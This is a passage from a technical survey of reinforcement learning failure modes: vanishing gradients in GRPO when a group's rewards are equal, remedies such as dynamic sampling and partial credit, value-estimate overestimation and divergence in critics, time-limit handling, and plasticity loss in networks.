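Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already shown that the problem extends beyond GRPO. They proved that the expected gradient for a prompt becomes tiny when the standard deviation of its reward is small, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. A simple version of the argument starts from the policy gradient with the average reward $\bar r$ as the baseline. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

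$$\big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\big\| \;\le\; \operatorname{std}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big\|^2},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. For a reward of 0 or 1 the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.07 for the robot with 50 steps to take. Sampling more attempts measures this gradient more precisely but doesn't make it larger. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the gradient of a nearly equal group, but it can do nothing for a group whose rewards are exactly equal.

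Razin and colleagues found that a short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning helped, even when it used correct answers for only 1 percent of the prompts.

### What equal groups do to a model

When Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in *Train Less, Learn More*, every attempt failed on more than 35 percent of problems. They also compared two variants of GRPO at successive checkpoints, dividing each variant's test score by the higher of the two scores. This relative score tended to be lower when every attempt failed on a larger share of problems, with a correlation of −0.86.

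The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that the missing signal caused the low scores. A weaker model fails every attempt on more problems, so the share of all-failed problems partly measures how good the model is.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this directly, using 190 problems from the MATH collection on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either succeeded in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. During GRPO training on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the *KL term*, the penalty for straying from the original model, dominated the update. In an ordinary batch, a zero-variance group can therefore waste time and also pull the model slightly back towards the original while other groups push it forward.

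The same work trained the model on single problems, including ten that it had failed in all eight initial attempts. On three of these the reward stayed at zero, and accuracy on a separate test, MATH-500, ended between 62.8 and 64.0 percent, compared with 64.0 before training. On the other seven the model eventually found a rewarded answer and learned to repeat it, and test accuracy ended between 48.0 and 71.4 percent.

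Rare successes can be riskier than no success at all, because GRPO reinforces a lone success in a group equally strongly whether the model reasoned well or guessed. In one case, the model gave the right answer to a geometry problem without any reasoning, and the checker accepted it. Training on that problem cut the average response length from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0 to 48.4 percent.

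### Replacing equal groups with better tasks

*Dynamic sampling*, part of the DAPO recipe, discards zero-variance groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. Under plain GRPO this loses no learning signal, because the discarded groups had none. It also keeps the amount of useful data per update steady and stops the KL penalty on those groups from pulling the policy toward the reference model.

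If a share $q$ of groups has equal rewards, filling the batch with the other groups takes $1/(1-q)$ times as many attempts. That is about 1.5 times as many at 35 percent and 5 times as many at 80 percent, the highest share that Liu and colleagues found among tool-using models. For the robot with 50 steps to take, 96 percent of groups of eight have equal rewards, so a full batch would need about 25 times as many attempts. This quickly becomes impractical in long tasks, where collecting the attempts takes most of the time.

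Predicting which tasks will give mixed results and sampling only those takes less compute. A wide range of success rates is suitable, since a group of eight attempts is mixed at least 83 percent of the time for any $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this by sorting the MATH training problems by how each model did in eight attempts before training. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on each set.

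| Model | Before training | All problems | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 19.7 |

Training on problems that the model sometimes solved gave the best results for all three models, and training on problems it never solved gave the worst results or close to it. But the lead over training on all the problems is too small to rely on. The smallest model's lead was 0.45 points, while a single extra correct answer on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, raises the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. The table is much stronger evidence against training only on unsolved problems than for removing them from a mixed set.

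Difficulty also changes as the model learns, so tasks sorted by difficulty before training need to be sorted again. The first sorting is rough anyway, because one success in eight attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 50 percent. A *curriculum* adapts to the model's progress by giving it harder tasks over time. In *Adaptive Curriculum Learning for RL-Based Arithmetic Reasoning*, a student project at Stanford, Hsu and He found that the rule for advancing mattered more than the order of the tasks. Their model improved when it advanced based on its success rate, but going from easy to hard was not enough by itself. The project covers only one arithmetic game, but the finding fits the formula, since a fixed schedule can leave the model at a level where the attempts in nearly every group earn the same reward.

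### Making the outcomes differ

Dynamic sampling can't help when there is only one task and the agent nearly always fails it. The designer then has to change the task or the reward so that attempts earn different rewards.

*Partial credit* rewards an attempt for how much of the task it completed. Suppose a task has five requirements and the agent has an independent 30 percent chance of meeting each. It meets all five in 0.24 percent of attempts, so with an all-or-nothing reward, 98 percent of groups of eight attempts earn nothing. If the reward is the share of requirements met, the chance that all eight attempts score the same drops to 0.04 percent.

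*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model that works with calendars, databases and other software. A second language model checked each attempt against a list of essential steps, and the reward was the fraction completed. After training on 3,000 tasks, the model scored at least 0.75 on 17.3 percent of test tasks, up from 7.7 percent. The comparison is with the same model before training, so it doesn't show how much an all-or-nothing reward would have achieved. A checklist can also reward steps that don't lead to a finished task, as Verma's grounding bonus did.

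*Starting nearer the goal* shortens the task without changing the reward. If the robot begins ten steps from the target, it succeeds with probability $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. Once it gets those last ten steps right with probability 0.99 each, the designer can move the start back by another ten. The robot then still succeeds about one time in three, and the designer can repeat the process until it starts from the beginning. This requires an environment that can start from any chosen state, and someone has to supply states that lie on a good route. A language model can get similar help from hints. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* mentions a method called Scaf-GRPO that offers guidance on problems where every attempt fails. The paper's own method rewrites hard problems so that the model reasons backwards, which makes rewarded attempts more common.

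*Step-level credit* gives the steps of one attempt different advantages. It can't create a difference that the rewards lack, even though it seems suited to long tasks. If every attempt earned zero, every step led to zero. The method therefore needs either rewards along the way or a critic that has already learned how promising each state is. With such a critic, the robot that falls at step 30 goes from a state with a value of $0.9^{21} = 0.11$ to one with a value of zero, so that step gets an advantage of −0.11, while the 29 before it get small positive ones. But a critic trained only on failures predicts zero for every state.

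For the 50-step walk, the remedies compare as follows.

| Change to the task | Groups with unequal rewards |
|---|---|
| None, 8 attempts per group | 4% |
| 64 attempts per group | 28% |
| Step-level credit with the same final reward | 4% |
| Partial credit for every ten correct steps | 97% |
| Starting ten steps from the target | 97% |

Partial credit and a nearer start give the same figure because both depend, at first, on whether the robot gets through ten steps. However, partial credit teaches the robot the beginning of the walk first, while a nearer start teaches it the end first. If the robot must do something unusual at the end, such as opening a door, starting at the door will help it discover that, but partial credit for walking won't.

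A discount can also break the tie in groups where every attempt succeeds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the goal after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and reaching it after 60 steps is worth 0.55, so the faster attempt gets a positive advantage. This is useful only if the designer wants speed.

### Drawing a signal from equal groups

Instead of discarding equal groups, some methods compare them with a baseline from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues replace the group's average with an estimate that can never be exactly 0 or 1. After $c$ successes in $n$ attempts it is

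$$\tilde u = \frac{c+1}{n+2}.$$

If all eight attempts fail, the baseline is 0.1, so each attempt's reward is 0.1 below it. If all eight succeed, the baseline is 0.9 and each reward is 0.1 above it.

Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, use a *historical baseline*. They sort prompts into clusters of similar problems and keep a running mean $\mu_h$ and variance $v_h$ of the rewards in each cluster. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

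$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \big[w\mu_h + (1-w)\mu_g\big]}{\sqrt{w v_h + (1-w)\sigma_g^2} + \delta},$$

where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the group's own mean and standard deviation. The weight $w$ is close to 1 when the cluster's history is reliable. If similar problems have succeeded 40 percent of the time and $w = 0.5$, every attempt in an all-failed group gets an advantage of −0.58, and every attempt in an all-successful group gets 0.87.

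What can a model learn from being pushed away from eight equally bad answers? Let $g$ be the gradient of an answer's log-probability. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, $g$ is zero, so

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{success}] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{failure}] = 0.$$

Making a failed answer less likely, with an advantage of $-b$, therefore moves the weights on average by

$$-b\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{failure}] = b\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{success}].$$

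This is the direction that makes successful answers more likely, so an all-failed group contains information. The amount depends on $p$. At $p = 0.3$, where eight failures in a row have a 6 percent chance of happening, the average push from each failure is 43 percent as large as the push from a success with an advantage of $b$. At $p = 0.05$ it is 5 percent as large. At $p = 0$ the average push is zero, and the update only adds noise.

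A problem's history therefore matters more than one group of equal rewards. If the model has solved the problem in 5 of its last 16 attempts, eight new failures are worth training on. If it has never solved it, discarding the group is safer. Zhang and colleagues' formula treats the two cases alike when it uses only the latest eight attempts. Their method partly compensates by first retrying all-failed problems, two attempts at a time, until one attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. This raised the share of problems with at least one success by 26 percent.

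The published results favour both methods over plain GRPO. Chang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7 percent on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 percent for their own GRPO run. Zhang and colleagues matched or slightly exceeded GRPO's accuracy with about half the computation. Neither comparison isolates how much the signal from equal-reward groups helps, because the historical baseline also changes the advantages in mixed groups, and much of Zhang and colleagues' reduction in computation comes from training on an average of 4.6 attempts per problem instead of 16.

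A historical baseline fails on the hardest tasks in the same way as the group's own average. If no attempt at any problem in a cluster has ever succeeded, the cluster's mean reward is zero, so the baseline and every advantage are also zero. The agent then needs partial credit, an easier starting point or a demonstration before any baseline can help.

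## Value estimates that drift or diverge

A wrong critic can give an agent a strong learning signal in the wrong direction. In the earlier robot example, the forward tilt has a value of 0.4. If lunging from it has a true advantage of −0.1, but the critic wrongly values the state after the lunge at 0.9, the estimated advantage is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, ignoring discounting. The update then makes the lunge more likely, pushing five times as hard as a correct critic would have pushed against it.

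If the robot then falls, the missing reward lowers the estimate of 0.9. Feedback like this corrects many such errors, but they last longer when the critic learns from its own estimates or from data that no longer match what the agent does.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Q-learning tends to overestimate because its target uses the highest of several estimates. Suppose a state offers $m$ equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one usually has a positive error. The largest error is below $x$ only if all $m$ errors are, so

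$$P(\max \le x) = \left(\frac{1+x}{2}\right)^m, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\max] = \frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove this result. With four actions, the target is too high by 0.6 on average.

Bootstrapping then passes the excess to the state before, where Q-learning again picks the highest of four estimates. If $b$ is the bias so far, each round changes it to $\gamma(b + 0.6)$, which settles at

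$$b = \frac{0.6\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 59.4 \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.99.$$

If no step can earn more than 1, no true value can exceed 100, so a bias of 59 is very large. But this worst case assumes that the actions are equally good in every state, every state adds new errors of the same size, and the task never ends. If one action is better than the rest by more than 2, it always has the highest estimate and the bias disappears. An agent that acts on its estimates also tries the overrated actions and collects data that correct the errors.

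Overestimation does harm when it is uneven across actions. A bias of 59 in every estimate would leave their ranking unchanged. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) notes that the bias is larger where actions have similar values and at the start of long trajectories. With the numbers above, an action that leaves 10 more choices before the episode ends is overestimated by 5.7, and one that leaves 100 is overestimated by 37.7. The robot would therefore take the long detour unless the true value of the direct route were more than 32 higher.

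In tests on 49 Atari games, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found that DQN overestimated its values in every one. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as the estimates began to climb. Their remedy, *Double DQN*, chooses the next action with the current network $\theta$ but takes its value from an older copy $\theta^-$:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a;\theta);\, \theta^-\big).$$

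Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network but takes that action's value from an older copy, which may not overrate the same action. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score rose from 93.5 with DQN to 114.7 with Double DQN. Only the learning target differed, so the gain is good evidence that overestimation was harming DQN. The effect varied by game, though. DQN played Pong optimally despite overestimating, and Double DQN scored about half as much as DQN in Centipede.

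*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out that Double DQN removes only part of the overestimation bias, because its second set of value estimates comes from an older copy of the same network and shares many of its errors. The original double Q-learning instead trained two separate value functions.

### When an estimate chases itself

Estimates can also grow without limit, even with no maximum involved. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain this with a two-state example from 1997. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The critic has one weight $w$ and estimates the first state at $w$ and the second at $2w$. Suppose the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. The target for the first state is then $\gamma \cdot 2w$, and an update that fits it exactly gives

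$$w \leftarrow 2\gamma w.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a weight of 1 grows to about 926 after ten updates. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it, because each update changes $w$ in proportion to $(2\gamma - 1)w$, which moves $w$ away from zero whenever $\gamma$ is above one half.

The *deadly triad* is the combination of three ingredients that makes this possible:

- **Function approximation.** Raising the first value also raises the second, because they share a weight. Separate stored numbers would not diverge.
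- **Bootstrapping.** The target contains another estimate. A target made only of the rewards received would be zero.
- **Off-policy data.** The data come from different behaviour than the agent's current policy. An agent learning from its own behaviour would update the second state many times for each update of the first, and those updates would pull $w$ back to zero.

DQN has all three, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, yet it learned to play many Atari games. To find out how, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained 336 variants on 57 games. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. Plain Q-learning produced estimates beyond that limit in 61 percent of runs. Correcting the overestimation while still bootstrapping from the current network reduced this to 33 percent, and double Q-learning that bootstrapped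 from an older copy of the network reduced it to about 10 percent.

No run diverged without limit, but estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves the same way if the critic has a second adjustable weight. Runs with impossible estimates tended to score badly, but a few played reasonably well with values around 1,000, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions in the same order.

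The older copy, or *target network*, delays the feedback. DQN refreshes it every 10,000 steps, and the targets stay fixed between refreshes while the network fits them. In the two-state example, the weight still diverges, but the refresh rate limits how fast. A target network therefore gives other data time to correct an error, but it can't help if no such data arrive.

### Divergence, stable bias and lag

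Comparing the critic's estimates with the returns the agent receives from the same states distinguishes divergence from stable bias, which can look alike on a learning curve. In divergence, the gap keeps growing and may exceed the largest possible return. In stable bias, the gap settles at some size. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) tested 1,000 small random tasks in which Q-learning greatly overestimated values and double Q-learning greatly underestimated them, yet both found acceptable policies. Those tasks had many near-optimal policies, so ranking actions wrongly did little harm. It would do more harm on a task with a single narrow route to the goal.

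A **lagging critic** is accurate for an earlier version of the policy. Suppose the true value of a state rises by 0.01 per update and the critic closes a tenth of the gap with each update. The critic then stays 0.1 too low for as long as the policy improves, so even average actions get a positive advantage. If the policy gets worse, the critic is too high and average actions get a negative advantage. Freezing the policy while the critic keeps training closes the gap, but it does not close a gap caused by divergence or stable bias.

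### Errors that add up over a long task

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studied *offline* learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. One task was a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row, where the right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The recordings covered every state and action, so poor exploration could not explain errors in the value estimates. DQN with one-step targets fitted its targets about as well as a version that counted 64 steps of actual rewards before bootstrapping. But the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal.

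Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show how this can happen. Let $Q_t$ be the estimate at step $t$ of a fixed route, and let $e_t = Q_t - r_t - Q_{t+1}$ be its mismatch with the one-step target. Without discounting, the true values have no mismatch, so the total error at the start of a route of $H$ steps is exactly

$$Q_0 - Q_0^{\text{true}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e_t.$$

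If the mismatches are independent and typically 0.1, a 400-step route has a typical error of $0.1\sqrt{400} = 2$ at the start. If they all have the same sign, the error is 40. A small training loss is therefore weak evidence that value estimates are accurate in the early states of a long task. On the combination lock, Xu and colleagues found that the one-step error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. Under the square-root rule, it would have grown less than threefold, so the mismatches must have grown, failed to cancel, or both.

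*Multi-step returns* shorten the chain by adding up $n$ actual rewards before bootstrapping. In the Atari study, going from one step to ten cut the share of Q-learning runs with impossible estimates from 94 to 21 percent. Park and colleagues also tried multi-step returns on simulated robots, with up to a billion recorded steps, and performance improved substantially on many tasks where standard methods had levelled off. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks had helped little on the combination lock task, and a network 35 times larger had not been enough for the robot tasks.

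Shortening the chain of decisions also helped the policy. SHARSA picks a subgoal several steps ahead and uses a separate policy to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods that made real progress on all four robot tasks, though no method mastered all four.

Multi-step returns have their own bias, because the recorded actions may be worse than those the agent would now choose. Xu and colleagues approximate the squared error at the start as

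$$\frac{H}{n}L + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 \bar A^2,$$

where $L$ is the average squared mismatch and $\bar A$ is the average advantage of the recorded actions. In the 400-step example, 16-step returns reduce the error from 2 to 0.5 if the recorded actions are as good as the agent's own. If each is worse by just 0.01 on average, the error rises to 3.8.

Their method, HQL, therefore extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic's value for that action is at least as high as its value for the best of several sampled alternatives. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, HQL averaged a success rate of 74 percent, compared with 49 percent for 8-step returns. Without the check, the same method did worst. About 77 percent of HQL's targets were ordinary one-step targets, and none used more than six steps, so the gain came from choosing which targets to extend. On eight longer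 tasks with episodes of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, a version that treats 25 movements as one decision reached 82 percent, compared with 53 percent for 100-step returns and 46 percent for 200-step returns, although with only one random seed. The check relies on the critic's ranking, so if the critic is badly wrong, HQL could extend targets through the wrong actions.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on fixed-length segments can make a good policy indistinguishable from a bad one, even with unlimited data.

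A lower discount also shortens the chain. *NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) revisits an early form of deep Q-learning on a physical cart that must balance a pole. A discount of 0.98 was a more robust default than no discounting, which required at least one extra trick to avoid early divergence. But a lower discount changes which policy is best, as it did for the pedestrians that stood still.

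### A time limit that looks like an ending

Most training programs cut episodes off after a set number of steps so that the agent sees varied situations. If a walking robot falls, the value of what follows is zero. If it is still walking when time runs out, the value is not zero, but many programs assign zero in both cases. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) why this distorts the critic's value estimates.

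Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it keeps walking. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking forever is worth 100. If episodes stop after 200 steps and every moment of the walk looks the same to the critic, one target in 200 is just 1, while the others are $1 + 0.99V$. The critic settles at

$$V = 1 + 0.99 \cdot \frac{199}{200}\,V \approx 67.$$

The error appears only once the robot can walk well, because early in training it falls before time runs out. The error can therefore stop an agent that had been improving. Pardo and colleagues often saw standard PPO at first keep pace with an agent that was given the remaining time as an input, then level off while the other agent kept improving. This happened, for example, on the simulated Walker2d and Humanoid robots.

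The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. A hopping robot trained this way learned to dive forward at the last moment to gain distance. If the limit exists only for training, the target at a timeout should be $r + \gamma V(s')$, as at any other step. With this change, a hopping robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

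In a grid world, storing more past experience badly slowed Q-learning when the agent didn't bootstrap at timeouts, because the frequency of timeouts changes with the agent's behaviour and old records become misleading. When the agent did bootstrap at timeouts, the amount stored hardly mattered.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant gains from bootstrapping at timeouts, particularly for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which reach the time limit more readily. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between the two kinds of ending the most consequential implementation detail, which is probably too strong for tasks where agents rarely reach the limit.

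The correction is easy to get wrong in code. After a timeout, the next value in the stored data belongs to the start of the next episode (*rl-triton*, 2026), so the program has to supply the value of the true next state separately. Another option is to let episodes run longer and use the extra steps only to complete the returns. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for the number of extra steps needed. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 extra steps keep the missing part of every return below 1.

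Language-model agents trained without a critic have no value estimate to bootstrap from. *ScienceIDE* (2026) trains agents to repair scientific software within 50 turns. Attempts that run out of turns or tokens still count towards the group's average reward, but the agent does not train on them. This avoids punishing good steps in an unfinished attempt, but it removes the direct pressure to finish on time.

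### Critics that fit their targets but miss the true values

PPO's data come from a recent policy, which avoids much of the deadly triad, but its critic can still be very inaccurate. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested critics on new data from simulated robots. The critics predicted their training targets accurately, but on Walker2d they were off from the true values by about 50 percent. The targets partly consist of the critic's earlier estimates, so a low loss mainly shows that the critic is consistent with those estimates.

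Even a poor critic that made the gradient estimates only slightly more consistent was very useful, since agents without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward. A wrong critic used only as a baseline mainly leaves more noise in the gradient, but its errors bias the gradient when the advantage also bootstraps from its estimates of later states.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that critics for language models can tell a promising answer from a poor one but miss changes in value within an answer, a problem it calls *value flattening*. Suppose the critic gives every token of an answer a value of 0.4, including those after a fatal mistake. If the advantage is the final reward minus this value, every token of a wrong answer with reward 0 gets an advantage of −0.4, so the critic assigns credit no more precisely than GRPO does.

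*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two causes of critic failure identified in earlier work. The first is that developers often start the critic from a reward model, which biases its initial estimates. The second is that the usual way of blending steps lets little of the final reward reach the early tokens.

### Training language models without a critic

Training a critic roughly doubles the memory needed, and *Le Critique* (2026) notes that methods without one often perform better when the critic fits poorly. Many developers therefore switched to GRPO, which has no critic but assigns credit to individual steps less precisely. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tries to restore that precision with a stronger critic.

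Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 runs. They approximate how closely a gradient estimate matches the true direction as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of rollouts in a batch, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the match that remains when the noise has averaged out. A perfect match is 1. Suppose a critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while group comparison gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 rollouts the critic's estimate is better, 0.57 to 0.30. With 10,000 rollouts it is worse, 0.80 to 0.95, because more data remove noise but not bias. The two are equal at 1,500 rollouts.

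The experiments broadly followed this pattern. The table shows how PPO's early lead changed as batches grew, up to 65,536 rollouts for the robots, 4,096 for mathematics and 2,048 for agents working in a computer terminal.

| Task | PPO relying heavily on its critic | PPO relying lightly on its critic |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | PPO no longer ahead from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
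| Mathematics problems | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | PPO no longer ahead from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tied at 2,048 |

On the robot tasks, GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer. Critics are therefore most attractive when rollouts take a lot of time or compute and batches are small, which is common in long tasks. But the critics in these experiments were also given information hidden from the agent, such as reference answers for the mathematics problems, so an ordinary critic might do less well. Each terminal result also comes from a single training run.

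### Keeping estimates within bounds

*Normalisation layers* rescale the network's internal activations to a standard size, so that an estimate can't grow just because the activations do. In the two-state example, rescaling the features from 1 and 2 to 1 and 1 gives both states the value $w$. Each update then changes $w$ in proportion to $(\gamma - 1)w$, which shrinks it towards zero. With only one feature, rescaling removes the difference between the states, but a network with many features can still distinguish states by the pattern of their features. Berseth cites several works that use normalisation to stop larger networks from diverging or collapsing, but notes that such work often only recovers the performance of smaller networks.

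A *classification loss* divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the critic to predict a probability for each. The estimate is the average of the bin values weighted by these probabilities, so it can't leave the range. The loss also limits the effect of an extreme target, because the gradient for each bin's score stays between −1 and 1, whereas the gradient of a squared error at the output grows in proportion to the error.

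Neither safeguard makes a target correct. Xu and colleagues used a classification-based critic for every method on their eight longest tasks, and 200-step returns still did worse than 100-step returns on seven of those tasks. Because every method had the same kind of critic, the results don't show how much the classification loss helped. Resetting part of a network can also clear bad estimates, though its main use is to counter plasticity loss.

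### When caution stops exploration

Algorithms such as TD3 train *twin critics* and use the lower of their two estimates. This counters overestimation but can cause underestimation. If both critics have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the lower estimate is too low by 1/3 on average. When the policy has already chosen the action, there is no maximum over actions to push the estimate back up, and repeated bootstrapping at $\gamma = 0.99$ can increase the bias to about −33.

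Like overestimation, underestimation matters most when it is uneven across actions. Critics tend to disagree about actions the agent has rarely tried, so taking the lowest estimate penalises unfamiliar actions more than familiar ones. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1 and every critic estimates it correctly, while a new action is worth 1.2 but each critic's estimate of it may be off by up to 1. The new action looks better in 60 percent of cases with one critic, 36 percent with two and 0.6 percent with ten. An agent that avoids the new action collects no data to correct the estimate, and may settle permanently for the familiar one.

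The arithmetic is clear, but it is less clear how often this stalls real agents. The underestimates in the 1,000 random tasks did little harm, but those tasks offered many good policies and so needed little exploration. Occasional random actions can also lead an agent to retry an action it has neglected. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't test an overrated action, so strong pessimism is easier to justify there than when the agent can try the action and see what happens.

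## Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent may explore widely, earn varied rewards and receive accurate advantages, and still stop improving because its network can no longer turn that information into better behaviour. To measure such plasticity loss, researchers often compare the trained network with a new one. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it in essence as

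$$L\big(U_n(\theta)\big) - L\big(U_n(\theta_{\text{new}})\big),$$

where $U_n$ stands for $n$ training updates on a new task, $L$ is the error that remains afterwards, $\theta$ is the set of trained weights and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is a set of random starting weights. If the trained network gets its error down to 0.3 and a new network reaches 0.1 in the same number of updates, the plasticity loss is 0.2.

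In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measure a network's ability to learn with a test that requires only that network. They shift each of its outputs by a random amount between −1 and 1, train it for a fixed number of updates to produce the shifted outputs, and record the share of the error it removes. The shifts are sines of random angles, so the squared error always starts near 0.5 per output. If it falls to 0.1, the network has removed 80 percent of the error.

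Both measures give the network the correct targets, so they separate plasticity loss from a missing learning signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) gives an example from the Atari game Up n Down. The researchers saved an agent's policy every 10 million frames, estimated the true values of the states each policy visited, and trained a network to fit these values one policy after another. The network lost plasticity even though it never had to explore.

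Plasticity loss also differs from forgetting. A robot that learns to walk on carpet and can then no longer walk on tiles has forgotten a skill, but it has kept its plasticity if it relearns the skill as fast as a new robot would learn it. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) distinguish plasticity loss from overfitting, which improves performance on the training data at the expense of new data, whereas curing plasticity loss should improve both.

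### Why the data keep changing

An agent's policy determines which states it visits, so every improvement changes the network's training data, even if the environment never changes. For example, when a robot that used to fall by step 20 learns to walk for 200 steps, most of its new data come from situations the network had never seen before.

The right answers also change during training. If the robot's chance of arriving rises from 5 to 90 percent, the critic has to raise its estimate for the starting state from 0.05 to 0.9. An action that used to be better than average may now be worse, so the policy network has to reverse a preference it has just learned. Training is therefore a series of many slightly different tasks, and the networks start each task with the weights they learned on the previous one.

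### What changes inside the network

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why those starting points get worse. One is that units stop responding. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative in every state the agent meets, the unit passes back no gradient and its incoming weights stop changing. A common measure, which Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, also use, scores unit $i$ by

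$$s_i = \frac{\bar h_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bar h_k},$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the average size of the unit's output and $n$ is the number of units in its layer. A unit is *dormant* if its score is below a small threshold such as 0.01. In *PRIME* (2026), 40 to 45 percent of the units became dormant in a multi-agent version of PPO, although the task stayed the same throughout.

Units can also become redundant. The *feature rank* estimates how many independent directions the outputs of the last hidden layer vary in. One version computes the singular values of those outputs over a batch of states, divides each by their sum to get shares $q_k$, and takes

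$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big).$$

The effective rank is 2 when two feature directions are equally important, but only 1.06 when one of them has a share of 99 percent. A low effective rank can be harmless for the current task and still leave the network with too few distinct features for the next one.

Weights tend to grow during training, which can slow learning. *SingularClip* (2026) explains why this happens in networks with normalisation layers. Doubling the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. A step of plain gradient descent is then half as long, and a step of any given length changes the output half as much, so the network learns a quarter as fast.

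Sharp curvature makes updates unstable. Suppose the error in one direction is $\frac{1}{2}\kappa x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best setting. An update with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x \leftarrow (1-\eta\kappa)\,x,$$

which overshoots by more each time once $\eta$ exceeds $2/\kappa$. A single very sharp direction therefore forces the whole network to use small steps. Researchers measure sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

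*Primacy bias* is over-commitment to early data. It is a particular concern for algorithms that repeatedly train on stored experience, because the oldest records have been available for longest. If an agent keeps every record and samples evenly from them after each step, then by step 1,000,000 the number of times it has used a record from step $t$ is proportional to $\ln(1{,}000{,}000/t)$. It has used a record from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000, even though the earlier record comes from a much worse policy.

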